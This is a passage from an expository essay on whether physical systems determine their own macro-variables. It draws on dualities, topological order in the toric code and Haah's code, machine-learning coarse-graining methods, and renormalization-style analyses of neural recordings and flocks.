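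Kadanoff and Ceva showed that the correlation between two spins in one magnet equals the correlation between two disorder operators in its dual. The hot phase thus has an order of its own, which the spins do not reveal:

| Quantity | Cold magnet, K = 0.617 | Hot magnet, K = 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average spin, in one ordered state | 0.978 | 0 |
| Average disorder operator | 0 | 0.978 |
| Average product of neighbouring spins | 0.961 | 0.352 |
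| Large-scale states | 2 | 1 |

The match fails only in the last row. A cold magnet's spins can be mostly up or mostly down, but flipping every spin leaves the boundaries between regions unchanged, so both states have the same counterpart. *Kramers-Wannier self-duality and non-invertible translation symmetry in quantum chains* (2024) gives this mismatch as a simple reason why the transformation has no inverse. In a finite magnet, the duality also changes the conditions at the edges. On an infinite lattice it is exact, but only for quantities that stay the same when every spin flips.

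### Particles that are not particles in the dual

In the quantum version of the duality between hot and cold magnets, both descriptions apply to a single system. *Locality from the Spectrum* (Cotler, Penington and Ranard, 2017) describes a chain of quantum spins in which neighbours interact with strength J and a sideways field of strength h tends to flip them. One can define new spins on the same chain, so that measuring a new spin along one axis shows whether two old neighbours agree, and flipping it along that axis flips every old spin to its left. The energy has the same form in the new spins, with J and h exchanged, apart from small terms at the ends. Both descriptions therefore have only short-range interactions.

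The two-dimensional Ising model has a third description, in terms of fermions. Kadanoff and Ceva multiplied a spin by an adjacent disorder operator and found that swapping two such products changes the sign, which is the defining property of fermions. The model's exact solution treats it as a collection of these fermions that do not interact.

Bosonization is a family of dualities between fermions and bosons, the class of particles that includes photons, in theories with one dimension of space and one of time. De Haro and Butterfield (2017), in *A Schema for Duality, Illustrated by Bosonization*, chose it as their main example because it holds exactly, whereas physicists know many other dualities only in special limits. One such duality relates the sine-Gordon model, which has a single bosonic field, to the massive Thirring model, which has interacting fermions. A basic fermion of the Thirring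 model corresponds to a kink in the sine-Gordon field, where the field passes from one resting value to the next. A basic boson of the sine-Gordon model corresponds to a composite of two Thirring fermions. So which particle is made of which depends on the description chosen.

These dualities can be derived by the same method. For the Ising model, one gives each bond its own sign, so that spins at different sites can flip independently, and adds a variable on each square to enforce the requirement that the signs around it multiply to +1. Summing over the original spins and the signs leaves only the added variables, which are the dual spins. In *Bosonization as Duality*, Burgess and Quevedo use the corresponding steps for continuous fields to derive the bosonization rules, including those for the Thirring model.

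Particle–vortex duality is a similar case in two spatial dimensions. In a thin superconductor, for example, a vortex is a point around which the phase of a field turns a whole number of times. The dual description treats vortices as charged particles, and conservation of their winding number becomes conservation of charge. De Haro and Cinti count the standard version as a quasi-duality because it holds only approximately. It is therefore weaker evidence against C1 than bosonization, since someone could argue that the description that remains accurate at short distances is the correct one.

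### What a coarse-graining program would find

Suppose an RSMI program receives samples of a critical Ising magnet and, separately, samples of its dual. According to the theorem of Gordon and colleagues, it should find the average spin of the block in each case. The critical magnet is its own dual, so the filters would look identical and the scaling dimension is 1/8 both times. But the second variable corresponds to the disorder operator of the first magnet, which the program could not have learned from the first set of samples because no block contains that operator.

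Away from the critical point, even the amount of information differs between the two descriptions. In their Ising runs, Gökmen and colleagues found one bit in the cold phase and almost none in the hot phase, and the dual of a cold Ising magnet is a hot one. RSMI is therefore not invariant under duality, even though the averages match exactly.

Quantum physicists have studied the same problem with entanglement entropy, which measures how strongly a region is entangled with its surroundings. *Entanglement Entropy and Duality* (2016) shows that dualities preserve this entropy if the list of quantities an observer can measure is translated too. But the full list for a region usually translates into an incomplete list for a region of the dual system. *Entanglement entropy and non-local duality* (2022) uses the full list in both systems and finds that the duality does not generally preserve local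 entanglement. An information measure based on regions therefore depends on which variables define the regions.

One published dispute concerns this issue. Oppenheim and colleagues searched for a conserved current in a gauge model that is its own dual at the disputed point. The duality leaves one of the two leading operators they found unchanged and reverses the sign of the other, so a program should find both from either side. The search did not find the current. Bonati, Pelissetto and Vicari, who had proposed the hidden symmetry, reply in *Comment on Machine Learning the Operator Content of the Critical Self-Dual Ising-Higgs* (2024) that the current would be local in the dual variables but non-local in the variables the program received, so the program could not have found it at any block size. Their reply relies on the conjecture that the duality translates fields into fields, whereas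 the duality guarantees only that the free energies of the two sides match. Still, the reply weakens the result, which excludes a local current in the recorded variables but leaves the hidden symmetry possible.

Other work trains networks to find dualities instead of macro-variables. Ferrari and colleagues gave their program an Ising magnet on an 8×8 lattice. It adjusted the coupling of a second magnet, along with a small network that translated pairs of neighbouring spins, until averages of nearby products agreed. Matching these averages did not single out one set of spins. In 15 runs at each coupling, the program found three kinds of solution: the original magnet, the antiferromagnet that differs only in notation, and the Kramers–Wannier dual. In the dual solutions, the network also identified the bonds of the dual lattice.

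The setup made that program's task a good deal easier. The program could adjust only one coupling, and it recovered the dual lattice only under one particular convention for relating horizontal bonds to vertical ones. When Ferrari and colleagues added more couplings, training became unstable and they found no new dualities. More recently, Heckman, Meynet and colleagues trained networks to trace dualities between supersymmetric gauge theories, represented as diagrams (*Learning to Trace Seiberg Dualities*, 2026). Their work tests how hard it is to get from one known description to another, and it uses no samples of a physical system.

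### Whether one description is the right one

One response is to be a realist only about what the duals share, which De Haro and Cinti call their common core. Their simplest physical example is light in empty space. Maxwell's equations stay the same if one replaces the magnetic field with the electric field and the electric field with minus the magnetic field. This duality rotates the complex field **E**/c + i**B**, which combines the two, by 90 degrees. The common core then contains an electromagnetic field, but no fact about which part of it is purely electric.

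De Haro and Cinti do not think this works for every duality. In their view, two theories are equivalent only if they are isomorphic and have an interpretation on which they describe the same things. They judge that the hot and cold Ising magnets fail the second condition, because a hot lattice and a cold one are different things. The quantum chain is a better candidate, because its two sets of spins belong to the same system.

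Someone could instead treat the duals as rivals, at most one of which is true. This keeps the idea that the system has one correct set of variables, but it creates a serious problem for C1. If both theories make the same predictions, neither an experiment nor a neural network can show which set is correct.

A third approach is to choose between the descriptions by some further criterion, most obviously locality. Cotler and colleagues ask how much one can infer from a quantum system's energy levels alone, without knowing what its parts are. A system with randomly chosen energy levels usually cannot be divided into parts that interact only locally. When such a division exists, they argue, it is almost always unique. Their proof assumes that at least one system with a unique division exists, and they found one numerically among short chains with nearest-neighbour interactions. This is some of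 the best support for C1 so far, because it suggests that the dynamics can often determine even the micro-variables, which no setting of RSMI could do. But locality cannot decide between the two descriptions of the Ising chain, because both are local.

Which description is simpler depends on the temperature, so simplicity does not settle the question either. In the cold phase nearly all the spins are aligned, so the magnet is easy to describe by its few flipped regions. In the hot phase the dual spins are nearly all aligned instead, so the dual description is simpler. De Haro and Cinti suggest thinking of some theories as curved surfaces and their dual descriptions as overlapping maps, each of which works best in its own region.

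A system's surroundings provide a better way to choose between dual descriptions. The duality of Maxwell's equations fails when electric charges are present, unless magnetic charges exist too. Similarly, a real magnet interacts with its surroundings. A compass needle responds to the average spin and not to the disorder operator, so anyone who wants to predict the needle has a reason to prefer the spins. This reason is objective, but it depends on both the magnet and the compass. A device that responded to disorder operators would be a reason to prefer the other description.

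Without such a device, C1 overstates what the system fixes. The critical temperature and the exponent ν are the same in every description, as is the full list of scaling dimensions for the critical Ising model, which includes 1/8 for the spin, 1/8 for the disorder operator, 1/2 for the fermion and 1 for the energy. But the descriptions differ in which of these operators are local. The lowest dimension that can be found from a block of spins is 1/8, but from a block of fermions it is 1/2, because the spin is not local in terms of the fermions. C1 therefore holds for the invariants whatever the micro-variables are, but it holds for the macro-variables only once something else, such as the locality of the interactions or a coupling to the outside world, has fixed the micro-variables.

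## Topological order and the limits of local coarse-graining

Even when the micro-variables are agreed on, a block of them may contain nothing worth keeping. In phases of matter with topological order, the large-scale structure depends on how the parts of the system fit together around an entire surface, and it can't be detected in any small region. A defender of C1 has to say what the system fixes when it has no local macro-variables.

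### The toric code

In *Fault-tolerant quantum computation by anyons*, Kitaev introduced the standard example, the toric code, as a way to protect quantum information. It puts one qubit on each edge of a square lattice that wraps around into a torus, the surface of a doughnut. A qubit gives 0 or 1 when someone measures it, but there are different ways to measure it, called bases, and a qubit with a definite value in one basis can be completely random in another. With k squares on each side, the lattice has 2k² qubits. In the states of lowest energy, called ground states, the qubits obey two local rules:

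- Around every square, the number of 1s is even.
- Flipping all four qubits that meet at a corner leaves the quantum state unchanged.

If we draw a short line across every edge that has a 1, the first rule ensures that the lines form closed loops. Flipping the qubits at a corner adds a small loop around that corner or reshapes existing loops. By the second rule, any two patterns are equally likely if such flips can turn one into the other. Measuring every qubit in this basis therefore gives a random pattern of loops.

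The flips can't change whether the number of 1s on a path of edges once around the torus is even or odd, because a flip at a corner changes either none or two of the edges on the path. The torus has two independent directions, which gives two parities and hence four ground states. A sphere has only one ground state, because every closed path encloses a patch of squares and the number of 1s on the path is always even.

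Reading a parity takes at least k qubits, because the path has to go all the way around the lattice. Kitaev proved that no measurement of fewer than k qubits can distinguish the four ground states. On a lattice with 100 squares on each side, measuring any 99 of the 20,000 qubits reveals nothing about which ground state the system is in. In the cold Ising magnet from the previous section, by contrast, measuring a single spin identifies the ordered state correctly about 99% of the time.

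### A block with nothing to keep

For a quantum system, the information that a block V shares with a distant environment E is the quantum mutual information,

I(V:E) = S(V) + S(E) − S(VE),

where S is the entanglement entropy of a region and VE is the two regions taken together. In the toric code, one can work it out by counting. Suppose a loop could cross the border of a disc at L places. Each crossing looks like a fair coin toss, but the total is even, since a loop that enters the disc must also leave it. That leaves 2^(L−1) possible patterns, and because only this pattern links the disc to its surroundings, the entropy is (L − 1) ln 2.

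Now take a sphere, with V a disc, the buffer a ring around it, and E the rest, which is also a disc. The sphere as a whole is in one definite quantum state, so the entropy of V and E together equals the entropy of the ring. The ring has two borders, of lengths L₁ and L₂, each with an even number of crossings. So

I(V:E) = (L₁ − 1) ln 2 + (L₂ − 1) ln 2 − (L₁ + L₂ − 2) ln 2 = 0.

An RSMI program would therefore have nothing to keep. Every coarse-graining of the disc scores zero, and so does tossing a coin.

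In practice, RSMI programs receive samples measured in one basis instead of the quantum state. Measurement cannot create information, so samples of the toric code also give zero mutual information in any basis. But zero mutual information in the samples does not imply zero in the quantum state. For example, two entangled qubits can share two bits of quantum mutual information and still give independent random outcomes when measured in the wrong bases.

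Choosing different blocks would help. Suppose the samples come from all four ground states on a torus, and V and E are separate bands that each wrap around it in the same direction. Both bands contain the same parity, because every square between them has an even number of 1s, so they share exactly one bit. But the physicist would have to know in advance that the block should be as long as the system. The network would also have to compute the parity of a long path, which no weighted sum of the qubits can represent.

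The dimer model has a similar constraint at each vertex, but RSMI could find its electric field because the field can be read from a block of dimers. So a local constraint does not by itself hide the large-scale variables.

### Topological entanglement entropy

The missing ln 2 in the entropy of a disc is the trace that topological order leaves on the sphere. Kitaev and Preskill, in *Topological entanglement entropy*, showed that for a large disc in any two-dimensional system with an energy gap above its ground state,

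S = αL − γ,

where α depends on microscopic details and γ, the topological entanglement entropy, does not. For a region whose border has several separate pieces, *Topological entanglement entropy of three-dimensional Kitaev model* (2018) gives the general rule of subtracting one γ for each piece. In the toric code γ is ln 2, or one bit.

It is hard to separate a small constant from a term that grows with the border, especially on a lattice, where borders have corners. Kitaev and Preskill divide the disc into three regions A, B and C that meet in the middle, then add and subtract the entropies of the regions and their unions so that the border terms cancel. Rearranged, their formula for the toric code becomes

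I(A:BC) = I(A:B) + I(A:C) + ln 2.

Region A shares one bit of information with regions B and C together that it shares with neither alone. The same thing happens if two fair coins are tossed and a third is set to heads exactly when the first two match. Any two of the coins are independent, but together they determine the third. RSMI cannot detect this kind of dependence because it maximizes a single mutual information between separated regions.

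The constant γ is also related to the system's particles. Breaking one of the two rules at a single place creates a particle, and there are two basic types, one for each rule. Moving one type around the other multiplies the quantum state by −1 however far apart they are, which never happens with ordinary particles. Kitaev calls such particles anyons and suggests that they are more fundamental than the number of ground states, because their existence implies that there are several ground states on a torus. For anyons of this simple kind, γ is half the logarithm of the number of types. The toric code has four types: the two basic ones, their combination, and the absence of any particle.

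This makes γ a good candidate for something the system fixes, with two qualifications. First, any system with four simple types has the same γ, so γ does not identify the phase. Second, according to *Universal lower bound on topological entanglement entropy* (2023), the measured constant can differ between two states of the same phase, although the textbook *Quantum Information Meets Quantum Matter* (2015) calls γ a universal quantum number. The 2023 paper also proves that the measured constant never falls below the value predicted from the anyons, so that minimum is the robust quantity.

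### Wegner's gauge theory

Franz Wegner found a classical model with similar behaviour in 1971, while looking for a dual of the three-dimensional Ising model. *Duality in generalized Ising models* (Wegner, 2014) gives a later account. In this model, now called Ising gauge theory, the spins sit on the edges of a cubic lattice, and the energy depends only on the product of the four spins around each square. Flipping all the spins on the edges that meet at a corner leaves these products unchanged. Any single spin therefore averages to zero at every temperature, as does any product of spins whose sign such a flip can change.

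The model still has two phases, and products of spins along large closed loops distinguish them. The average of such a product falls exponentially with the area the loop encloses above the transition temperature, and with the loop's perimeter below it. If the average for a large square loop is 0.5, doubling the loop's sides doubles the perimeter and quadruples the area, so the average drops to about 0.25 in the cold phase and 0.06 in the hot phase. Wegner used duality to show that no local quantity can distinguish the phases. The averages of local products in one phase translate into averages of local products in the other, and since the hot phase has no long-range order, neither does the cold one.

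With a wide buffer, RSMI should therefore find almost nothing in either phase. It should find more at the transition, where correlations between local energy fluctuations fall only as a power of distance. Oppenheim and colleagues found leading operators at the critical point of a related gauge model. So RSMI can detect a transition without finding the variable that distinguishes the two phases.

### Entanglement renormalization

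These failures are specific to one kind of coarse-graining. In *Entanglement renormalization and topological order*, Aguado and Vidal (2007) instead coarse-grain the quantum state itself. Before merging a block of qubits, their method applies reversible operations across the block's border to undo short-range entanglement. Some qubits are then no longer entangled with the rest and can be dropped without losing information.

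This works exactly for the toric code. Each step leaves 12 of every 16 qubits in a known, unentangled state. The remaining qubits obey the same two rules on a lattice with twice the spacing, so the toric code on an infinite lattice is a fixed point. On a torus, every step also preserves the parities. Five steps reduce a lattice with 64 squares on each side and 8,192 qubits to a 2×2 lattice with eight qubits. The four ground states go through identical steps and differ only in the state of these eight qubits.

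Renormalization can therefore handle topological order if it removes local entanglement instead of keeping the information a block shares with a distant region. In a toric code, this removes every local detail and leaves the topological information. But Aguado and Vidal designed each operation by hand from the known rules, rather than learning the procedure from data.

### Learning topological phases

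Early neural networks could distinguish topological phases, but they needed labelled data and a suitable architecture. In *Machine learning phases of matter*, Carrasquilla and Melko (2016) trained networks on labelled samples of two-dimensional Ising gauge theory, half from zero temperature and half from infinite temperature. The zero-temperature samples obey the same even-number rule as a measured toric code. A standard network of the type that had classified Ising magnets with up to 99% accuracy did no better than guessing. A convolutional network, which slides small filters across the lattice, classified all 10,000 test samples correctly.

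Carrasquilla and Melko then tested what the network had learned by altering the samples. When they disrupted the large loops but kept most of the local rules intact, its classifications did not change. The network recognized the phase by checking individual squares and had learned nothing topological. Local checks are enough for this task because a random configuration on their lattice of 256 squares obeys the rule everywhere with probability 2^(−255).

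In *Identifying topological order via unsupervised machine learning*, Rodriguez-Nieva and Scheurer (2018) grouped samples of the XY model by topology without using labels. Each spin in this model is an arrow that can point anywhere in a plane. At low temperature on a torus, the arrows turn through a whole number of circles along each direction, and small changes to the arrows cannot alter these winding numbers. Their method, a diffusion map, is based on a random walk between similar samples. The walk can reach any sample with the same winding numbers through a chain of small changes but almost never crosses to another group, so the number of groups can be determined from the statistics of the walk.

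From 2,500 samples, the method found all five groups at low temperature and put the transition at 0.90 ± 0.05 in units of the coupling, against a known value of 0.89. However, Rodriguez-Nieva and Scheurer had chosen the five windings and prepared 500 samples of each, so the method did not have to discover which groups to include. They also chose the measure of similarity and compared whole configurations, so they did not test whether the winding can be detected from a small block.

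Later work applied the idea to true topological order. The review *Machine learning applications in cold atom quantum simulators* (2025) reports that diffusion maps also separated the two phases of Ising gauge theory, and that another method distinguished topological from trivial phases in snapshots from a trapped-ion experiment. *Classifying topological neural network quantum states via diffusion maps* (Teng, Sachdev and Scheurer, 2023) used the toric code, but had to account for different network settings that describe the same quantum state.

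*Quantum circuit complexity and unsupervised machine learning of topological order* (Che, Gneiting and colleagues, 2025) bases its measure of similarity on the physicists' definition of a topological phase. Two states belong to the same phase if a short sequence of local operations, whose length does not grow with the system, can turn one into the other. The number of operations needed is hard to compute, so Che and colleagues use two substitutes, one based on the states of pairs of qubits and the other on entanglement entropies. Both separated a 32-qubit toric code from random unentangled states. These are easy to tell apart because every pair of qubits in the toric code looks completely random, unlike pairs in an unentangled state. The entropy measure worked better when they scrambled the states with random local operations.

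*Autonomous phase discovery* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the most automated attempt so far. Its program compresses ground states with a neural network, then changes the system's couplings in the direction that makes the compressed state least like the earlier ones. It is given no information about which phases exist. In a quantum version of Ising gauge theory, it crossed the transition from both sides. But the lattice was only 2×3, the program received the full quantum state, and, as Zhou and colleagues note, a model with one coupling and two phases leaves only one other phase to find.

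They also ran it on a model of non-interacting electrons with 50 couplings and an unknown number of topological phases. With 300,000 trials, it typically found 207 phases, while random search found 139. Here the network's input covered all electron momenta at once, so it had global information from the start. Interacting systems remain much harder, and *Machine Learning and Deep Learning in Quantum Materials* (2026) calls classifying their topological phases perhaps the greatest challenge in condensed matter physics.

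These programs sort states into phases. None returned the loop parities as variables, so even the successful ones do not provide a topological counterpart to P2.

### Haah's code

The toric code at least forgets its lattice, since it has four ground states on a torus of any size. Haah's code does not. It belongs to a family called fracton models, whose particles cannot move freely. In Haah's code, no local operation can move an isolated particle at all. The model has two qubits at each site of a cubic lattice and rules that involve eight qubits each. Haah (2013), in *Bifurcation in entanglement renormalization group flow of a gapped spin model*, gives formulas for the number of ground states when opposite faces of the lattice join up:

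| Sites on each side | Ground states, toric code | Ground states, Haah's code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 4 | 2⁶² |
| 17 | 4 | 4 |
| 32 | 4 | 2¹²⁶ |
| 33 | 4 | 4 |

Adding one layer of sites in each direction changes the number of ground states by a factor of more than 10¹⁸. *Fractal Subsystem Symmetries, 't Hooft Anomalies, and UV/IR Mixing* (2023) describes such dependence on lattice size as a severe form of UV/IR mixing, in which large-scale behaviour depends on short-distance details.

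The number of ground states in Haah's code depends on the lattice's width, and grouping the qubits into larger cells does not remove this dependence. If ordinary entanglement renormalization worked, it would end with a fixed number of qubits that store the choice of ground state, but the required number keeps growing for widths of 16, 32, 64 and so on. In the Wen plaquette model, a close relative of the toric code, the dependence on width is an artefact of how the lattice divides into cells. The model has two ground states on lattices of odd width and four on those of even width, but the difference disappears once the cells contain two qubits each.

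Haah found that one renormalization step turns his model, known as Haah's code, into a copy of itself and an independent new model in a different phase, both on a lattice with twice the spacing. The same step splits the new model into two copies of itself. After ten steps there is one copy of Haah's code and 1,023 copies of the new model, so coarse-graining makes the description longer.

The size dependence also hinders simulations. *Error Resilience of Fracton Codes and Near Saturation of Code-Capacity Threshold* (2025) conjectures that Haah's code can tolerate errors in about 11% of its qubits, close to the theoretical limit, but nobody has confirmed this numerically because different sequences of lattice sizes behave so differently.

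### Which form of C1 survives

If macro-variables are relevant operators, the toric code has none, because no weak local disturbance grows with scale. Kitaev showed that such disturbances separate the energies of the four ground states by an amount that shrinks exponentially with the width of the lattice. On that definition, P3 is vacuously true, and C1 implies nothing about the toric code, even though it has obvious large-scale structure.

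C1 holds up better if macro-variables can depend on paths around the whole system. The toric code fixes its parities very firmly, since every path in the same direction gives the same parity. We have some freedom in choosing the two directions, but the parities along one pair determine those along any other, much as the dimer filters from separate runs were interchangeable.

This version of C1 answers a different question from the one RSMI addresses. RSMI identifies what a block reveals about distant places, which in the toric code is nothing. The parities, the anyons and the minimum value of γ are what no short sequence of local operations can change. C1 therefore still holds relative to a given question, but "what matters at long distances" is too vague to count as the question because it covers both of these.

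In Haah's code, the system still determines the answer to the second question, but that answer includes the exact number of sites and grows as that number increases. A system can therefore completely determine its large-scale structure even when no small set of macro-variables summarizes it.

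## Neurons, flocks and swarms

Physicists could check a coarse-graining of magnets, dimers or the toric code against the system's known rules, but nobody can write down an energy function for a mouse's brain. The standard RG also assumes homogeneity, symmetry and locality, as *Biological detail and graph structure in network neuroscience* (2025) points out, and a network of neurons has little of any of these. Physicists have tried to renormalize brains anyway, using recordings in place of a model. *Statistical mechanics for networks of real neurons* (2024) likens such a recording to the output of a simulation whose model we don't know how to write down. If the approach works, C1 might extend to systems that nobody understands from the bottom up.

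### Coarse-graining a hippocampus

*Coarse-graining, fixed points, and scaling in a large population of neurons* (Meshulam, Gauthier and colleagues, 2018) is the best-known attempt. The mice carried a gene for a protein that glows when a neuron is active. Each mouse ran on a styrofoam ball to move along a virtual track while a microscope filmed a patch of its hippocampus half a millimetre wide. One patch contained 1,485 neurons, recorded 30 times a second for 40 minutes.

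Neurons make connections right across a patch of this size, so physical distance is a poor guide to which ones belong in the same block. Meshulam and colleagues used correlation as a substitute for distance:

1. Pair the two neurons whose activity is most strongly correlated, then the most correlated two of those left over, and so on until every neuron has a partner.
2. Add up the activity in each pair, and rescale the sum so that its average when nonzero is 1.
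3. Treat the pairs as the new units and repeat.

After k rounds, each cluster contains K = 2ᵏ neurons. The data determine only the grouping. Taking the sum was the physicists' choice.

A recording is too short to reveal the joint probabilities of all the clusters, so they tracked the statistics of individual clusters. A longer paper, *Coarse-graining and hints of scaling in a population of 1000+ neurons* (Meshulam, Gauthier and colleagues, 2018), reports four power laws for the 1,485 neurons:

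- The variance of a cluster's total activity grew as K to the power 1.40 ± 0.06. The exponent would be 1 for independent neurons and 2 for perfectly correlated ones.
- The negative logarithm of the probability that a whole cluster is silent grew as K to the power 0.88 ± 0.01, against 1 for independent neurons. If a typical neuron is silent 98% of the time, 256 independent neurons are all silent 0.6% of the time, but with this exponent the figure is 7%.
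- Inside a cluster, the variances of the principal components (patterns of joint activity, ranked by how much variance each accounts for) fell as rank to the power −0.71 ± 0.06.
- The time over which a cluster's activity stays correlated grew as K to the power 0.16 ± 0.02, so clusters of 256 fluctuate about 2.4 times more slowly than single neurons.

By the central limit theorem, sums of many weakly correlated variables approach a Gaussian distribution. The distribution of the clusters' nonzero activity instead approached an exponential, and its shape barely changed as the clusters grew. In a magnet, this would be a sign of a critical point.

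A variant of the method drops principal components instead of merging neurons. On a uniform lattice the components are waves, and those with the least variance usually have the shortest wavelengths. Dropping them therefore resembles an RG step that removes short wavelengths. Meshulam and colleagues kept fewer than 1% of the components, and the distribution was still not Gaussian.

They ran three controls. First, they shifted each neuron's recording by a random amount of time, which preserves its own rhythm but destroys its correlations with the others. The scaling disappeared, and the variance and silence exponents both came out at about 1. Second, they simulated a network with random connections, which didn't show the scaling either. Third, they simulated place cells, neurons that are active only when the animal is in a particular place. The simulated cells had the same place preferences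 as the real ones but were otherwise independent, and they deviated systematically from the power laws.

Unlike RSMI, the procedure merges whatever is most correlated and has no buffer. In the dimer test, its first round would merge the pairs of decoy spins that RSMI ignored. Its clusters are therefore not candidates for relevant operators in the sense of P2. The exponents might still be properties of the brain, as Meshulam and colleagues suggest. They doubt that there is a single best coarse-graining of neural activity, but expect universal features not to depend on the choice.

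### Other brain areas and other animals

Across three mice, the exponents mostly agreed within measurement error. But the variance exponent ranged from 1.40 to 1.73, about twice the spread that measurement error would explain.

In *Quasi-universal scaling in mouse-brain neuronal activity*, Morales, Di Santo and Muñoz (2021) applied the procedure to electrical recordings from 16 areas of the mouse brain. They found scaling in all of them, with similar exponents whether the mice were resting or performing a task. The scaling disappeared when they shuffled the spikes. They call the exponents "quasi-universal" because the values vary more between brain areas than they should between magnets in the same universality class.

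Other groups have since reported variance exponents near 1.5 in animals from worms and zebrafish to macaques. *Early psychosis shows deviations in scaling behaviour within a critical regime* (2026) extends the method to human brain scans. The scans measure neural activity only indirectly, and the events extracted from them depend on how researchers convert the signal to on and off states.

### Testing the method on known models

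The procedure has to work on systems with known critical points before its results on brains can mean much. Nicoletti, Suweis and Maritan tested it on the Ising model in *Testing the critical brain hypothesis using a phenomelogical renormalization group* (2020). On a d-dimensional lattice, the component variances should fall with an exponent of 1 − 2Δ/d, which is 7/8 for the two-dimensional magnetization. They measured 0.88 ± 0.03, so the method can recover a scaling dimension without using information about which spins are neighbours.

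The main test was the contact process, a model of spreading activity in which active sites switch off at one fixed rate and switch on their inactive neighbours at another. Below a critical spreading rate, all activity eventually dies out. At the critical rate, the component exponent was again close to the expected value. At a rate 10% higher, the variance and silence probability still followed power laws with non-trivial exponents. The other measures were better at detecting the departure from criticality. The power law in the component variances disappeared, and dropping components led to a Gaussian distribution.

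Nicoletti and colleagues also simulated neurons that don't interact but share one randomly varying probability of firing. In this model, dropping components gave a false sign of criticality, while merging pairs correctly gave no scaling. They concluded that the signatures are necessary but not sufficient for criticality, and recommended using both versions. Since Meshulam and colleagues had used both, Nicoletti and colleagues thought the claim about the hippocampus should still hold.

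### Scaling from hidden inputs

Later that year, *Latent dynamical variables produce signatures of spatiotemporal criticality in large biological systems* (Morrell, Sederberg and Nemenman, 2020) described a model that passes both tests without a critical point. It has 1,024 neurons with no connections between them. Ten hidden inputs, which could stand for things like arousal or head position, drift slowly and randomly, and each neuron responds to all ten with its own random weights. Given the inputs at any moment, each neuron fires independently of the others. Half the neurons also respond to the mouse's position.

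Neurons that do not interact cannot have a phase transition of their own. Even so, the model's exponents resemble the measured ones:

| Exponent | Independent neurons | Hippocampus, three mice | Average of 16 brain areas | Hidden-input model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Variance | 1 | 1.56 ± 0.16 | 1.38 ± 0.08 | 1.37 ± 0.01 |
| Silence | 1 | 0.87 ± 0.015 | 0.79 ± 0.03 | 0.84 ± 0.01 |
| Component variances | no power law | 0.76 ± 0.06 | 0.84 ± 0.14 | 0.65 ± 0.01 |
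| Correlation time | 0 | 0.22 ± 0.10 | 0.21 ± 0.04 | 0.27 ± 0.01 |

(The errors for the mice are the spread between animals, while those for the model come from comparing parts of one simulation.) The match isn't perfect, but the model is about as close to the hippocampus as other parts of the brain are. The distribution of activity also stays non-Gaussian when components are dropped.

The result does not need fine-tuning. Scaling appeared with five or more inputs, as long as at least half of the neurons responded to them, and it persisted despite large changes in how fast the inputs drifted. Position alone did not produce scaling, which explains why the simulated place cells had not shown it. Morrell and colleagues expect the same signatures in any system, including social ones, where a few changing influences drive many mostly silent parts.

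This objection weakens the case for C1 more than the case for scaling. In the model, the macro-variables that matter are clearly the ten inputs, because all the neurons are independent once the inputs are known. The clusters are mixtures of the inputs, and the exponents don't show what the inputs are or how many there are. A brain and a set of unconnected neurons can therefore have nearly the same exponents even though their large-scale variables have quite different origins.

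### Replies to the objection

Morales and colleagues accept that the pairing procedure can't settle whether the activity is critical, so they looked for other evidence. In a network where neurons excite and inhibit one another, stronger connections eventually make the activity unstable. They estimated how close the network is to that point from the spread of covariances across pairs of neurons, on a scale where 1 is the onset of instability. Extrapolated to 10,000 neurons, the estimate averaged 0.978 ± 0.009 over brain areas. Their simulation of a randomly connected network near the onset of instability, with no shared inputs, gave a variance exponent of about 1.28 and a correlation-time exponent of about 0.21.

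This shows that interactions near an instability could produce the scaling, but not that they do. The estimate comes from a theory of interacting networks, so it assumes that interactions cause the covariances. Morales and colleagues acknowledge that hidden inputs may also contribute, and they leave modelling the two together to future work.

Nascimento, Castro and Cambrainha (2025), in *The phenomenological renormalization group in neuronal models near criticality*, offer another defence of the method. They simulated two networks of 10,000 neurons with known critical points and analysed 256 neurons from each, since real recordings also capture only a small sample. The distribution left after dropping components was clearly non-Gaussian only very close to the critical point. The variance exponent was a less sensitive test of criticality, but in one model it matched the value of 1.5 found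 in many animals only within 4% of the critical point.

They also found that the analysis can produce false positives. It divides time into bins and records whether each neuron fired in each bin. Bins of 25 milliseconds made a quiet, non-critical network look critical, because nearly every entry was zero, and bins of 120 milliseconds did the same for a busy one. Making the bins proportional to the average interval between spikes solved the problem. However, neither of their networks had slowly varying hidden inputs, so the study did not test Morrell and colleagues' alternative.

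### What the mouse uses

Even if the hippocampus is critical, its clusters may not represent anything that matters to the mouse. The best evidence that they do comes from place cells. Fewer than half of the recorded neurons were place cells on this track, but Meshulam and colleagues found that after several rounds of merging, essentially all the clusters responded to particular places. The procedure had no information about the mouse's position, but neurons that fire in the same place are correlated for that reason, so any method that groups correlated neurons would tend to preserve place information.

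Data from the visual cortex support the opposite conclusion. Morales and colleagues split neural activity into a part that recurred when a mouse saw the same pictures again and a background part. In the recurring part, the component exponent was above 1 and depended on how complex the pictures were. It was 0.73 ± 0.08 in the raw data and slightly lower in the background. The nearly universal exponents therefore mostly describe activity largely unrelated to what the mouse is looking at.

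One can also design the coarse-graining to keep information about a chosen target. *Probabilistic Models, Compressible Interactions, and Neural Coding* describes a procedure that compresses groups of eight neurons, and then pairs of the compressed variables, keeping as much information as possible about one chosen neuron at each step. This is an information bottleneck, and choosing a different neuron could give different variables. One could instead compress the present to predict the future, as in the cyanobacteria experiment. None of these methods shows that a variable guides behaviour, which would take an intervention such as stimulating a cluster that responds to one place and seeing whether the mouse acts as if it were in that place.

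Research on neurons also lacks a theory that predicts the exponents. *Phase transitions in in vivo or in vitro populations of spiking neurons* begins to address this by applying the RG to a model of spiking neurons. It places slices of brain tissue in the directed percolation universality class, which includes the contact process, and intact brains in the Ising class. Research on animal groups has had theories of this kind for longer.

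### Toner and Tu's theory of flocks

In 1995 John Toner and Yuhai Tu proposed a theory that treats a flock as a fluid, with a density and a velocity **v** at each point. They did not derive it from the habits of birds but wrote down the terms that symmetry allows. In simplified form, the velocity obeys

∂**v**/∂t + γ(**v**·∇)**v** = (a − b|**v**|²)**v** + D∇²**v** − ∇P + noise.

The term with a and b sets a preferred speed, the term with D aligns neighbouring birds, and P is a pressure. No direction in space is special, so the equation keeps its form when everything rotates. The number of birds is conserved, which gives a second equation for the density. In an ordinary fluid γ must be 1, because the laws are the same for an observer drifting with the flow. For birds, the air provides a preferred frame, so γ can take other values.

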